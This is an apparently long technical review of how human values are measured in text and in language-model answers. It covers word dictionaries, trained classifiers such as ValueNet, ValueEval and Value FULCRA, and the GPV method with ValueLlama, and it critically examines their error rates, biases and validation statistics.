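By this count, the reply is mostly about security, but a human reader would say it argues against playing it safe and tells the person to follow their own wishes.

Negation is one source of error, because "no danger" counts the same as "danger". Ponizovskiy and colleagues tried to correct for this in the essays they studied by accounting for words such as "not", "very" and "but". The average correlation with the questionnaire fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14, although it rose a little for the three values with the weakest correlations. This makes sense if the counts measure what preoccupies an author, because someone who keeps denying danger is still thinking about it. But a user who asks a model for advice cares whether the model recommends something or advises against it.

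The words "threat" and "caution" describe the father, but the count assigns them to the reply. Ye and colleagues give a similar example from a human text, in which "friendly" and "goal" describe the writer's deskmate and "money" appears because someone picked some up. The count treats all three as evidence of the writer's own values. The writer is also happy about a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. Both express achievement, but the text uses no word from the achievement list, so the dictionary misses it, just as it misses the self-direction in "Quit". Ye and colleagues chose this example to show the advantages of their own method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Their method's scores correlated with the dictionary's at less than 0.1 for each of the four higher-order groups.

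A word can also have a different meaning in context from the one the dictionary assumes. The dictionary lists "act" under self-direction, which leads to false counts in texts about the theatre. In a subtler case, Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that American Republican manifestos used more self-direction words than Democratic ones, although surveys usually associate self-direction with the left. They argue that individual freedom is part of the tradition Republicans want to preserve, so words like "liberty" can serve a conservative goal.

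In their supplement, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl applied the dictionary to the PVQ items, each of which psychologists wrote to express a single value. The three achievement items contained only one achievement word, so at least two of them would score zero for achievement. Only 9 of the 14 dictionary words in the security items came from the security list, and only 11 of the 17 in the universalism items came from the universalism list. In the universalism items, "weak" counted towards power and "different" towards stimulation. A map based on these counts did not reproduce the value circle, perhaps because there were so few words to count. If the dictionary does poorly on sentences written to be clear about values, a low score on an ordinary answer is weak evidence that the value is absent.

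### Unequal lists and common words

The lists also differ in length and in how common their words are. Self-direction has 140 words and security has 85, so self-direction has more chances to match. A few everyday words can matter even more than list length. In the English-language web frequencies that Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl report for the dictionary's words, one word accounts for about 29% of all occurrences from the tradition list.

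From their figures, one can work out what a text with no particular priorities would look like. The third column below shows each list's share of all dictionary words on the web. The fourth shows its share in ChatGPT's answers to the PVQ-RR items, averaged over the prompts that didn't ask for that value.

| Value | Words on the list | Share on the web | Share in ChatGPT's answers when not prompted |
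|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 140 | 17% | 19% |
| Achievement | 88 | 15% | 12% |
| Conformity | 129 | 11% | 10% |
| Universalism | 103 | 11% | 15% |
| Benevolence | 95 | 11% | 12% |
| Power | 102 | 11% | 10% |
| Security | 85 | 8% | 6% |
| Hedonism | 97 | 6% | 5% |
| Stimulation | 120 | 5% | 8% |
| Tradition | 109 | 5% | 2% |

The two rankings have a Spearman's rho of 0.87, with self-direction first and tradition last in both. The values that a model raises without being asked mostly follow the frequency of ordinary English words here, although they ought to be the most informative part of its answers. The chance level of 0.10 for concept validity is therefore only an average across values. Based on web frequency, it would be nearer 0.17 for self-direction and 0.05 for tradition, so tradition's score of 0.36 is further above chance than the average suggests.

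Fischer and colleagues also examined word frequency but reached a different view. They predicted the counts for the ten values from the median frequency of each list's words and from how important people in nine countries rated each value. With the items as prompts, the human ratings were a slightly stronger predictor than frequency (standardised weights of 0.63 and 0.54), and they suggest that the model may reflect what people care about. With the value names as prompts, frequency was the stronger predictor (0.62, compared with 0.19 for the ratings). Ten data points are too few to settle which matters more, and medians leave out the effect of the few very common words that contribute a large part of any count.

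A researcher can reduce the problem by dividing each count by the rate expected from ordinary English, or by comparing texts that different authors wrote for the same prompt. Neither step helps with negation or with words about other people.

### Word lists in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still mention value dictionaries, mainly as tools for analyzing human writing. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes their use on social media posts and political speeches, and *Whose Values?* (2025) lists the Personal Values Dictionary alongside newer trained models. In research on language models, word lists tend to be used more narrowly. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), for example, uses them to sort statements from a values survey into those describing active goals and those describing restraint.

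Counting words in model text remains common for other purposes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human drafts edited by people with human drafts edited by models, using the overall distribution of words and a dictionary of emotions. Much of the difference in word counts therefore comes from the editing rather than the topic. The same comparison would give a study of values the baseline that the ChatGPT experiment lacked.

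Another approach works in reverse and derives the word list from a trained model. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) records how strongly each text activates the model's ten value dimensions, then identifies the words associated with each value. It weights words by TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection. The resulting list helps explain what the model responds to, but it also reflects the model's mistakes.

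Some researchers now treat value words as a source of error. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ask a language model to rate answers, and they tell it in the prompt that a text may contain words like "benevolence" or "security", but that these must never raise a score by themselves. The model has to judge what the text recommends. An answer that says it "supports benevolence" gets a low rating unless it advises caring for or helping someone.

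## Classifiers trained to recognise values in text

A classifier trained on whole sentences labelled with values may detect the self-direction in "you should quit". A dictionary misses it because none of those words is on its list.

Researchers usually start with an encoder, a language model such as BERT or DeBERTa that has already learned general patterns of language and turns a text into a list of numbers. They add a final layer that converts those numbers into a score for each value. They then train the model on thousands of labelled sentences, adjusting its weights slightly whenever its scores differ from the labels.

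### A separate yes or no for each value

A sentence can express several values or none. "Save six months of living costs, then do what you have always wanted" concerns both security and self-direction, while "the restaurant would seat 40 people" concerns no value. In the test data for the main benchmark of recent years, 49% of sentences carry no value and 6% carry more than one. The classifier therefore scores each value separately, with a probability between 0 and 1, instead of picking one value per sentence.

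During training, each value adds its own penalty:

penalty = −ln(p) if the annotators said yes, and −ln(1 − p) if they said no

Here p is the probability the classifier gave. Suppose it gives security a probability of 0.2. The penalty is 1.61 if the annotators said yes and 0.22 if they said no. Training reduces the sum of these penalties over all values and sentences.

This makes rare values easy to miss. If a value appears in one sentence out of 100, the classifier can keep its penalties low by giving nearly every sentence a probability close to 0.01, and a higher one only when the evidence is strong. Many sentences that express the value then fall below 0.5, the usual cut-off for labelling the value as present.

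### The training data, from everyday scenes to news

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built *ValueNet*, an early large dataset for the ten values. It contains 21,374 descriptions of everyday situations, averaging about 12 tokens, taken from an existing collection on social norms. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the definition of one value and judged how a situation affected it, answering "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which the researchers coded as +1, −1 and 0. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a qualification test.

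Four workers judged each situation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was moderate at 0.48. The researchers kept only situations on which at least three of the four agreed, so the training data contains few of the ambiguous cases that are common in ordinary text. They had also found the situations by searching for words related to each value. The data therefore probably underrepresents situations that express a value without a typical word, which a dictionary would also miss.

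BART had the best accuracy on the original dataset, at 67%. But it scored zero on "no", one of the three possible answers, meaning that it didn't correctly identify a single situation that went against a value.

The ValueEval shared tasks, competitions in which teams build systems for the same data, moved the field to longer and more public kinds of writing. The 2023 edition used arguments from sources that included religious texts and political discussions. According to *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, each argument consisted of a premise, a conclusion and the premise's stance toward the conclusion, and systems had to identify the values behind it. Values are easier to find in arguments than in text that only reports events, because people give reasons when they argue for a conclusion.

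The 2024 edition used news articles and political manifestos. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the organisers' page, describes about 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words from the ValuesML project. In each sentence, human annotators following written guidelines highlighted the shortest passage that expressed a value, assigned it one or more of the 19 refined values, and marked whether the value was attained or constrained. For example, the guidelines label a call to do more to protect the environment as the nature form of universalism, attained.

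Applying the guidelines requires judgements that a word count can't make. A sentence about budgets or costs expresses power over resources only if the money is an important part of the reasoning. The definitions also separate benevolence from universalism, and personal from societal security, by who benefits.

The English version has 74,231 sentences, about 86% of them machine-translated from eight other languages. About 90% of the sentences come from news.

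### Why 97% accuracy can mean little

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences express hedonism, and a classifier flags 30 sentences, 10 of them correctly. It has wrongly flagged 20 sentences and missed 10, so it classifies the other 970 correctly, an accuracy of 97%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98%.

F1 is a more useful figure because it ignores the hundreds of easy cases in which a value is absent. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds:

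precision = 10/30 = 0.33

recall = 10/20 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

A classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of 0. Researchers usually report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the values, so humility, which is nearly 40 times rarer than societal security, counts just as much.

The errors also distort the value profile. A researcher who counts flags will report hedonism in 3% of sentences instead of 2%. This overestimate varies with how often a model expresses hedonism, so it does not cancel out when models are compared. The classifier wrongly flags 20 of the 980 sentences without hedonism, or about 2%. If it made errors at the same rates on two other models, one that never expressed hedonism would still appear to express it in 2% of sentences, all of them false alarms. One that expressed it in 4% of sentences would appear to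 do so in 4.0%, but about half of those flags would be false alarms.

A researcher who knows the two error rates can correct for this:

corrected prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.030 − 0.0204) / (0.50 − 0.0204) = 0.02, which is the true figure. But the error rates have to come from labelled text similar to the text being scored. If the false-alarm rate on a model's answers were 1% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be 4%.

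### Current accuracy on the 19 values

Two studies from 2026 tested classifiers on the 2024 news and manifesto data. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* gave the classifier one sentence at a time. A standard DeBERTa model reached a macro-F1 of 0.282 with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to around 0.30, a value chosen on separate validation data, raised the score to 0.315 without retraining. Averaging the probabilities of three DeBERTa models gave the best result, 0.332.

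About two-thirds of the total gain came from moving the cut-off, and the same step also helped a second encoder, RoBERTa. This fits the penalty calculation above, since a cut-off of 0.5 misses too many cases of rare values. (A cut-off chosen for the best F1 won't necessarily flag the right number of sentences, so the prevalence problem remains.)

More elaborate designs did not improve the classifiers much. Adding word-list features or sentence topics raised macro-F1 by at most 0.005 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance variation between training runs. A two-stage system first determined whether a sentence expressed any value, then classified which one. It scored 0.302, compared with 0.316 for a one-stage classifier with the same features, because the first stage discarded some sentences that expressed a value.

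The first stage was quite accurate by itself, with an F1 of 0.73. Detecting that a sentence expresses some value is much easier than identifying which of 19 it expresses. After adjusting for how common each value is, the classifier tends to confuse values that are close together on the value circle. The ten pairs it was most prone to mix up were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 expected by chance. Adding up related values should therefore hide some of these errors, but it can't recover values that the classifier missed entirely.

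In the other study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) asked what extra information would help. Their newer DeBERTa model scored 0.260 when it read only the sentence and 0.285 when it also read the surrounding document. Context helped hedonism most, raising its F1 by 0.10. A sentence that reports an event often leaves out why anyone cares about it, and the rest of the document may supply the reason.

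They also wrote 58 short passages that define the values and explain how to tell similar ones apart, and gave the classifier the two passages closest in meaning to its input. This raised the score to 0.314. When they retrained the classifier with two randomly chosen passages instead, the score was 0.311. The classifier apparently benefited from having definitions, but their relevance to the sentence mattered little. The passages could also mislead the classifier. In one sentence, an official concedes that irregular arrivals must be handled better. Annotators labelled it as expressing conformity to rules, but the classifier, when given a passage on societal security, added security as a second label.

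Yeste and Rosso also prompted three general-purpose language models without labelled examples. The models had 12 to 123 billion parameters, and none was a current frontier model. The best scored 0.241. DeBERTa had the advantage of training on text from the same corpus, so the comparison doesn't show that small trained models are better in general.

Evidence on whether larger trained classifiers do better is mixed. In Yeste and Rosso's tests, the large version of DeBERTa did not reliably beat the base version. On the 2024 leaderboard, one team scored 0.38 with an extra-large multilingual model and 0.35 with the large version of the same model. Its best entry scored 0.39, the highest in the competition and above the scores in both 2026 studies. The team also trained that entry on the validation data, while the 2026 studies deliberately used modest computing resources or tightly controlled comparisons.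 A team aiming for the highest score today could probably do better than 0.33, but even 0.39 is close to the F1 in the hedonism example.

The average hides large differences between values:

| Value | Share of test sentences | Best F1 in any test by Yeste and Rosso | Top 2024 entry, Touché |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Security: societal | 7.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
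| Hedonism | 0.9% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-direction: thought | 1.2% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Rarity explains part of this. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the six values that appear in more than 4% of sentences averaged an F1 of 0.40, and the eight that appear in less than 2% averaged 0.24. Humility had only about 30 examples in the test set, so its score could change a lot with a different sample.

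The nature form of universalism is rare but has the highest score of all, and tradition is rarer still and also scores well. Both have distinctive vocabulary, such as "climate" for nature and "heritage" for tradition. Self-direction in action is more common than either but scores badly, probably because people express independence in many different ways. More labelled examples would probably help with humility but may help less with self-direction. This is a problem for anyone measuring language models, because Chetvergov and colleagues' scorer detected self-direction in more than a quarter of the answers they collected.

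### A text that criticises power

Both 2026 studies measure presence only. They merge "attained" and "constrained" into a single label that records whether a sentence refers to a value. Take this invented answer from a model:

> The director sacks anyone who contradicts him. Nobody should have that much control over other people's jobs.

Like any presence score, theirs would count both sentences towards power (in its dominance form), although the answer opposes it.

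The 2024 labels for attained and constrained don't fully solve this. They record what happens to a value in the sentence, which may not match the writer's attitude to it. The first sentence describes a director who has the control he wants, so an annotator could reasonably mark power as attained, although the writer disapproves. A report that a factory has poisoned a river describes a constraint on nature, but the writer may care about nature a great deal. To find out what a model supports, a scorer needs labels for the writer's attitude.

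Classifiers are much better at deciding whether a value is attained or constrained than at finding the value in the first place. The best entries in the 2024 competition had an F1 of 0.83 on this task, and a plain BERT model had 0.81. The task included only values that annotators had already found in a sentence, so these scores don't reflect errors in finding them. If a classifier finds half of the references to a value and judges the direction correctly for 83% of those, it gets both steps right for only about 41% of all references.

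### Value FULCRA, trained on models' answers

ValueNet and ValueEval consist of text written by people. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) instead labelled answers written by language models, recording whether each answer supported or opposed each value. They published a later version in 2024, but the figures here come from the preprint.

The dataset contains 5,000 model answers, two for each of 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators judged each answer on 58 concrete items, which are easier to understand than the ten values they belong to. The labels were +1 for an answer that clearly aligned with a value, −1 for one that opposed it and 0 for no connection. The results were then converted into ten scores per answer, one for each value.

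GPT-4 did most of the labelling. It labelled each answer five times under different prompts, for example with the items in another order or with an instruction to act as a psychologist, and the majority label was used. Where the five versions disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology reviewed and corrected the combined labels. In a check on 200 answers, GPT-4's labels under different prompts agreed with each other about as well as human annotators did.

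The human annotators agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues treat this as evidence for the labels' quality. It could also mean that people tend to accept a label they have already seen. Either way, a classifier trained on this data mostly learns to label answers as GPT-4 does.

One question is about the price of a hitman. An answer that warns about the law and suggests getting help receives +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that lists prices receives −1 for conformity and security, and +1 for achievement. The second answer seems to get the achievement label for completing the user's task, since it does not recommend ambition or success to anyone. The answers supported achievement more than any other value, and a classifier trained on these labels may give a high achievement score to almost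 any helpful answer. Annotators of news articles look for text that refers to success or competence, so two classifiers that both report "achievement" can be measuring different things.

The classifier takes the definition of one value, the question and the answer as input, and outputs −1, 0 or +1. It does this for each of the ten values. The best version, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was 83.2% accurate. Accuracy was 93.5% for hedonism and 94.4% for stimulation, but only 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence.

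Hedonism and stimulation seldom came up in the answers, so a classifier that always predicted 0 would have been right most of the time. The five models that the researchers tried all scored between 93.5% and 94.4% on hedonism, as one would expect if they mostly predicted 0, and between 55% and 69% on benevolence. The higher accuracy on hedonism therefore does not show that the classifier recognises it better than benevolence. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy here, not F1 scores, so readers cannot tell how many of the few hedonistic answers the classifier found.

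FULCRA's training data suits the measurement of language models better than news does, because it contains whole answers, the questions that prompted them and a judgement of whether each answer supports or opposes a value. But the questions are about crime, abuse and other dangers, where a good answer tends to defend safety and the law. An everyday question, such as whether to open a restaurant, usually gets a different kind of answer. ValueLlama, the trained scorer in Ye and colleagues' method, avoids some of this mismatch by scoring short extracted opinions instead of whole answers.

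### When the text is unlike the training data

A classifier's published F1 score depends on the mix of text it was tested on. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the same classifier scored 0.320 on sentences translated into English and 0.254 on sentences originally written in English. The gap came from how often the sentences expressed a value rather than from the language. Values appeared in 54% of the translated sentences and 28% of the original English ones, and the gap disappeared when the researchers matched the two groups on the number of values per sentence.

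In the hedonism example, if 4% of sentences expressed hedonism instead of 2%, and the classifier kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. The best cut-off would probably change too. A team that moves a classifier from news to model answers therefore can't assume that its F1 or best cut-off will stay the same, even if its recall and false-alarm rate do.

A classifier trained on news probably works less well on advice from a chatbot. News rarely discusses a reader's family or savings, and Touché warns annotators that personal security and the caring form of benevolence will seldom appear unless a text describes individual experiences. Chatbot advice is often about these subjects. Because the classifier was trained on few examples of the values that matter most in such advice and many examples of societal security, it may put a sentence about someone's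 emergency fund in the wrong category.

ValueNet's situations are also single short descriptions, while a chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs and give arguments for both sides before it recommends anything. A classifier trained to give one label to a short scene has not been trained to assess a long answer. Splitting the answer into sentences solves the length problem but removes context, and Yeste and Rosso's DeBERTa models scored higher when they had the full document.

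Yeste and Rosso warn that their results may not carry over to social media, speeches or longer essays. They did not test their classifiers on another dataset because the existing ones use different labels, which cannot be translated one-to-one. To use one of these classifiers on model answers, a researcher needs a sample of those answers with human labels to choose a new cut-off and estimate the error rates. The sample must be large enough to contain the rare values. If hedonism appears in 1% of sentences, a random sample needs about 5,000 sentences to include 50 examples of it.

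## Extracting opinions from text and scoring them

To avoid the mismatch between short training texts and long answers, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) uses one language model to turn each answer into a list of short opinions. A second language model scores each opinion for values. The method dates from 2024, and Ye and colleagues published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025.

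The method draws on selective perception, the idea that people notice what matters to them, which psychologists were testing in the 1940s. When a town plans a new park, someone who values hedonism will talk about the recreation, and someone who values economic efficiency will talk about the cost. This is why Ye and colleagues call the extracted opinions "perceptions".

### From a long answer to a list of opinions

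Ye and colleagues first cut the text into pieces of about 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. They chose a small size because it gave better results in the next step, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo reads each piece and lists the perceptions in it. The prompt requires each perception to express a value of the text's author, to be indivisible and to make sense by itself, and the whole list to leave out nothing relevant. In the prompt's example, a diary entry about a religious training programme becomes two perceptions, one about the joy of seeing old classmates and one about appreciation for a teacher.

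Suppose an answer recommends saving money and then adds, "That matters more than your job title." The second sentence is unclear on its own, so a good extractor would rewrite it as "Financial safety matters more than job titles", which a scorer can judge without the rest of the answer. It would also leave out the anxious father's caution in the earlier restaurant example, because that is not the opinion of the model that wrote the reply.

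Four graduate students trained in psychology checked 88 perceptions extracted from 20 blog passages. On average, they accepted 90% as value-laden and accurate about the author, 96% as indivisible and 88% as understandable without context. They judged that the extractor had found about 94% of the perceptions it should have found. Bloggers mostly write about their own feelings, though. Extraction is harder when a chatbot lists reasons for and against quitting a job, because the extractor must identify which reasons count as the chatbot's own opinion.

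### Scoring one opinion

The third step uses ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that Ye and colleagues trained further for this purpose. For each perception and each value, ValueLlama answers two questions. Is the perception relevant to the value? And does it support the value, oppose it, or could it go either way? The score comes from the probabilities of the possible answers:

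score = p(support) − p(oppose)

This formula applies only if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and ValueLlama's answer to the second question is "support" or "oppose". Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured for that perception.

Take a model that answers the question about a team whose plan differs from its own vision. Its answer contains the sentence "I would hear the others out, but I'd rather follow my own judgement than a plan I think is wrong." The extractor might turn this into "Preferring one's own judgement to a team plan one thinks is wrong". With invented probabilities, the scoring could go like this:

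| Value | p(relevant) | p(support) | p(oppose) | p(either) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.91 |
| Conformity | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.79 |
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | unmeasured |
| Tradition | 0.21 | not needed | not needed | not needed | unmeasured |

Achievement passes the relevance test but drops out because "either" is the most probable answer. The last step averages the scores for each value. If the model's other answers produce conformity scores of +0.88 and −0.90, its overall conformity score is (−0.79 + 0.88 − 0.90) / 3 = −0.27.

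A score of +0.91 means that ValueLlama assigns a very high probability to the opinion supporting self-direction. The score doesn't measure how strong that support is, so "I like to choose for myself" and "I would give up everything to be free" could both score 0.9. Because ValueLlama usually assigns a high probability to one label, the average score for a value is close to the share of supporting opinions minus the share of opposing ones. Across the 17 language models that Ye and colleagues tested, 2,666 opinions supported self-direction and 536 opposed it, a difference of 67 percentage points. The models' average score was 0.65. For conformity, the difference was −43 points and the average score was −0.41.

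GPV's scoring fits awkwardly with the theory behind the method. Selective perception is about what people notice, so someone who brings up recreation ten times should score higher on hedonism than someone who brings it up once. GPV gives them the same score if they are equally favourable each time. Ye and colleagues define the result as the relative importance of each value, but it is closer to a measure of how consistently someone approves of a value when it comes up.

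ValueLlama's prompt has fields for the perception and the name of the value, but no separate field for a definition. Researchers can therefore measure any value that has a name, which Ye and colleagues call open-vocabulary measurement, but two values with the same name get the same score. The PVQ-40 and the Life Values Inventory, another questionnaire, both measure a value called achievement. The models rated themselves differently on the two scales because the items differ, but each of the 17 models has identical GPV scores for the two.

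### ValueLlama's accuracy

Ye and colleagues trained ValueLlama on two collections, ValueBench and ValuePrism. ValueBench contains about 2,000 items from 44 psychological questionnaires, covering 453 values. ValuePrism contains everyday situations written by people, with values and labels that language models generated and people checked. The researchers kept 50 of the ValueBench values out of the training data and used the 200 items for those values as a test. They gave the same prompt to GPT-4 Turbo and to Kaleido, an earlier model built for judging values.

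| Scorer | Accuracy on relevance | Accuracy on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

ValueLlama did best on both questions, though it had not trained on the values tested. The direction test was a little easier than it looks, because a scorer that always answered "support" would get 73% (146 of 200 items). ValueLlama got eight more items right than GPT-4 Turbo on that test.

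The relevance test probably also included 200 unrelated pairs, since 79.8% matches 319 correct answers out of 400 but no whole number out of 200. Ye and colleagues made the unrelated pairs in the training data by matching items and values at random. If they did the same for the test, most of those pairs would be easy to reject, such as an item about keeping a tidy desk paired with spirituality. Scoring real answers requires harder distinctions, such as whether an opinion about helping a neighbour concerns benevolence, universalism or both, and random pairs rarely test these.

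Questionnaire items are also cleaner than perceptions, because psychologists write each item to express one value. ValueBench includes the PVQ-40, so unless the ten Schwartz values were among the 50 that the researchers held back, ValueLlama learned what security and tradition mean partly from that questionnaire's items.

### The test on 791 blogs

Ye and colleagues first tested GPV on text written by people. They selected 791 blogs of more than 1,000 words each and ran the standard checks that psychologists apply to a new questionnaire.

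To test stability, they checked whether each perception had the same direction as its author's average for that value. It did in 86.6% of 48,888 cases. But most opinions about most values are favourable, whoever writes them. One can calculate from their counts that giving every blogger the same profile, opposed to conformity and in favour of the other nine values, would match 84.5% of the perceptions. Measuring the bloggers individually adds only about two points, so the 86.6% is weak evidence that GPV picks up stable differences between people.

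For the value circle, Ye and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of values was across bloggers and drew the usual map. Values from the same higher-order group mostly clustered together, but conservation lay further from the other three groups than the theory predicts. They suggest that values in real writing may differ from values in self-reports. The similarity measure may also have contributed, because they used the cosine, which does not subtract each value's average first. Two values that nearly all bloggers support at around 0.8 will have a cosine close to 1 even if the bloggers' scores on them are unrelated. Conformity, which averaged about −0.42, will look distant from all the popular values.

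The third check compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary on the same blogs. The two methods' matching scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09 for the four higher-order groups. For the ten values, the correlations ranged from 0.00 for hedonism and power to 0.14 for achievement, with an average of 0.07. In a sample of 791, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero. The dictionary's score for a value correlated most strongly with GPV's score for that same value in only five of the ten cases. The dictionary's universalism score, for example, correlated at 0.03 with GPV's universalism score and at 0.13 with its stimulation score.

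Ye and colleagues call these correlations "not strong" but in line with the theory, since most have the predicted sign. They attribute the low correlations to the dictionary, which misses values that a text implies without naming. This explanation has some merit, because a low correlation does not show which method is wrong, and the dictionary agreed only weakly with people's own ratings in the studies described earlier. If the dictionary correlates with a person's actual values at 0.2, GPV correlates with them at 0.35, and their errors are unrelated, the two methods would correlate at 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. The result is therefore equally compatible with GPV being a moderately good measure or a poor one, so it can't count as confirmation.

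GPV and the values dictionary agree much less than language models and older text measures do in other fields. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the two kinds of measure for concepts such as corporate culture, innovation and sentiment. The average score of seven language models correlated with the older measures at up to 0.56. For sentiment the correlation was only 0.29, although the models agreed with each other at 0.85. Replacing a dictionary with a language model evidently changes what a researcher measures.

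In the last check on people, men scored higher on values such as power and stimulation, and women on values such as benevolence, as in earlier research. This is encouraging, but men and women may also blog about different subjects, and the subject affects the score.

### Seventeen models and three ways to measure them

Ye and colleagues then applied GPV to the answers that 17 language models gave to five open questions per value. The largest models were GPT-4 Turbo and a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers compared GPV with two other tools. The first, which they call self-report, gave each model the original questionnaires. The second, ValueBench, turns questionnaire items into requests for advice. For example, an item about equal rights becomes a question about whether the user should believe in equal rights, and another language model rates how far the answer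 leans towards "yes".

GPV's consistency on this data was 86.8%, almost the same as for the bloggers, and the same objection applies. Giving all 17 models the same profile, against conformity, tradition and power and for the other values, matches 86.5% of the perceptions. Every model leaned the same way on seven of the ten values. On the three where the models differed, consistency was 58% for tradition, 60% for hedonism and 70% for power, compared with 50% for guessing.

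With GPV, neighbouring Schwartz values correlated positively across models and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts. With the questionnaires and ValueBench, almost all the values correlated positively with each other, even those on opposite sides of the circle, which suggests acquiescence. Centring those scores did not produce the expected pattern.

They also looked at pairs of related values from different questionnaires, which a good measure should rank in similar ways:

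| Pair of related values | Self-report | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV did better on average and on three of the four pairs. But each correlation is computed from 17 models, so a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.84. The models are also not independent, since six of them are different sizes of the same Qwen release. The correlations in the self-report column use even fewer models, because Vicuna-7B and Gemma 2B gave no usable answers to most of the relevant questionnaires.

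Some of the GPV correlations depend heavily on a single model. Vicuna-7B scored 0.41 on self-direction, while the other 16 models all scored between 0.61 and 0.73. When the correlations are recalculated from the published scores without Vicuna-7B, the one between individualism and self-direction falls from 0.61 to −0.04. The first and third pairs hardly change, and the last rises to about 0.50, so the average drops to about 0.44. GPV still outperforms the other tools. The value circle also becomes less clear, at least for one of its main conflicts, because the correlation between self-direction and conformity weakens from −0.63 to −0.32.

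A more basic problem with these pairs is that GPV can score the same perception for every value. In a questionnaire, each item counts towards one value, so two related values correlate only if the model gives similar ratings to different items. In GPV, an opinion in favour of living independently is likely to count as support for both individualism and self-direction, so the two scores will rise and fall together. Much of the 0.57 could reflect ValueLlama scoring near-synonyms consistently, which is useful in a scorer but is weak evidence about the models.

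### Predicting which model is safer

A measure of values is more useful if it predicts behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried to use the 17 models' value scores to predict which of two models was safer, as measured by SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and other safety tests. They trained a linear classifier on nine models (36 pairs), used four more to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining four. They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the models.

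| Tool | Average accuracy | Spread over the 30 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56.7% | ± 26.0 |
| ValueBench | 67.8% | ± 20.6 |
| GPV | 85.6% | ± 14.1 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Four test models make only six pairs, so each pair is worth almost 17 percentage points, which explains the large spreads. GPV got about five of the six pairs right, ValueBench four, and the questionnaires between three and four.

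Each row uses the set of values that worked best for that tool. GPV's best result came from six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed for comparing national cultures, such as long-term orientation and power distance, and used no Schwartz values. With the ten Schwartz values alone, GPV's accuracy was 73% ± 16. Ye and colleagues tried 15 combinations of value systems, and the highest of 15 noisy results tends to overstate accuracy.

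GPV also had an advantage in this test because its scores came from the models' answers to 100 prompts from SALAD-Bench's own data, while the questionnaires asked about values in general. If a model refuses to help with a burglary, the refusal can raise both its safety score and its score for security or for concern about others, so predicting one from the other is closer to measuring the same behaviour twice. Ye and colleagues regard using these prompts as a strength, because a model may express different values in different contexts and GPV can measure the context that matters. That is reasonable if the goal is a readable summary of how models behave on risky requests. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the prompts, and it doesn't show that GPV would predict behaviour in a new setting better than a questionnaire would.

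### A value circle without any respondents

Ye and colleagues say GPV reproduces the value circle so well because ValueLlama learned during training how values correlate, which makes its measurements more coherent. They present this as an advantage, but it also means the circle may be a property of ValueLlama that would appear whatever the measured models were like.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items on par with human data* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier to believe. The researchers used a language model to convert the text of each of the 57 PVQ-RR items into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They didn't ask anyone to answer the items. Instead, they treated each position in the list as if it were a person who had rated all the items.

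At first this produced almost no negative correlations, because all the items are short sentences about what is important to someone, so their embeddings share a large component. The researchers solved this by subtracting the average of the 57 embeddings from each one. For example, suppose two items have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the 10 stands for the shared component. Their cosine is 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

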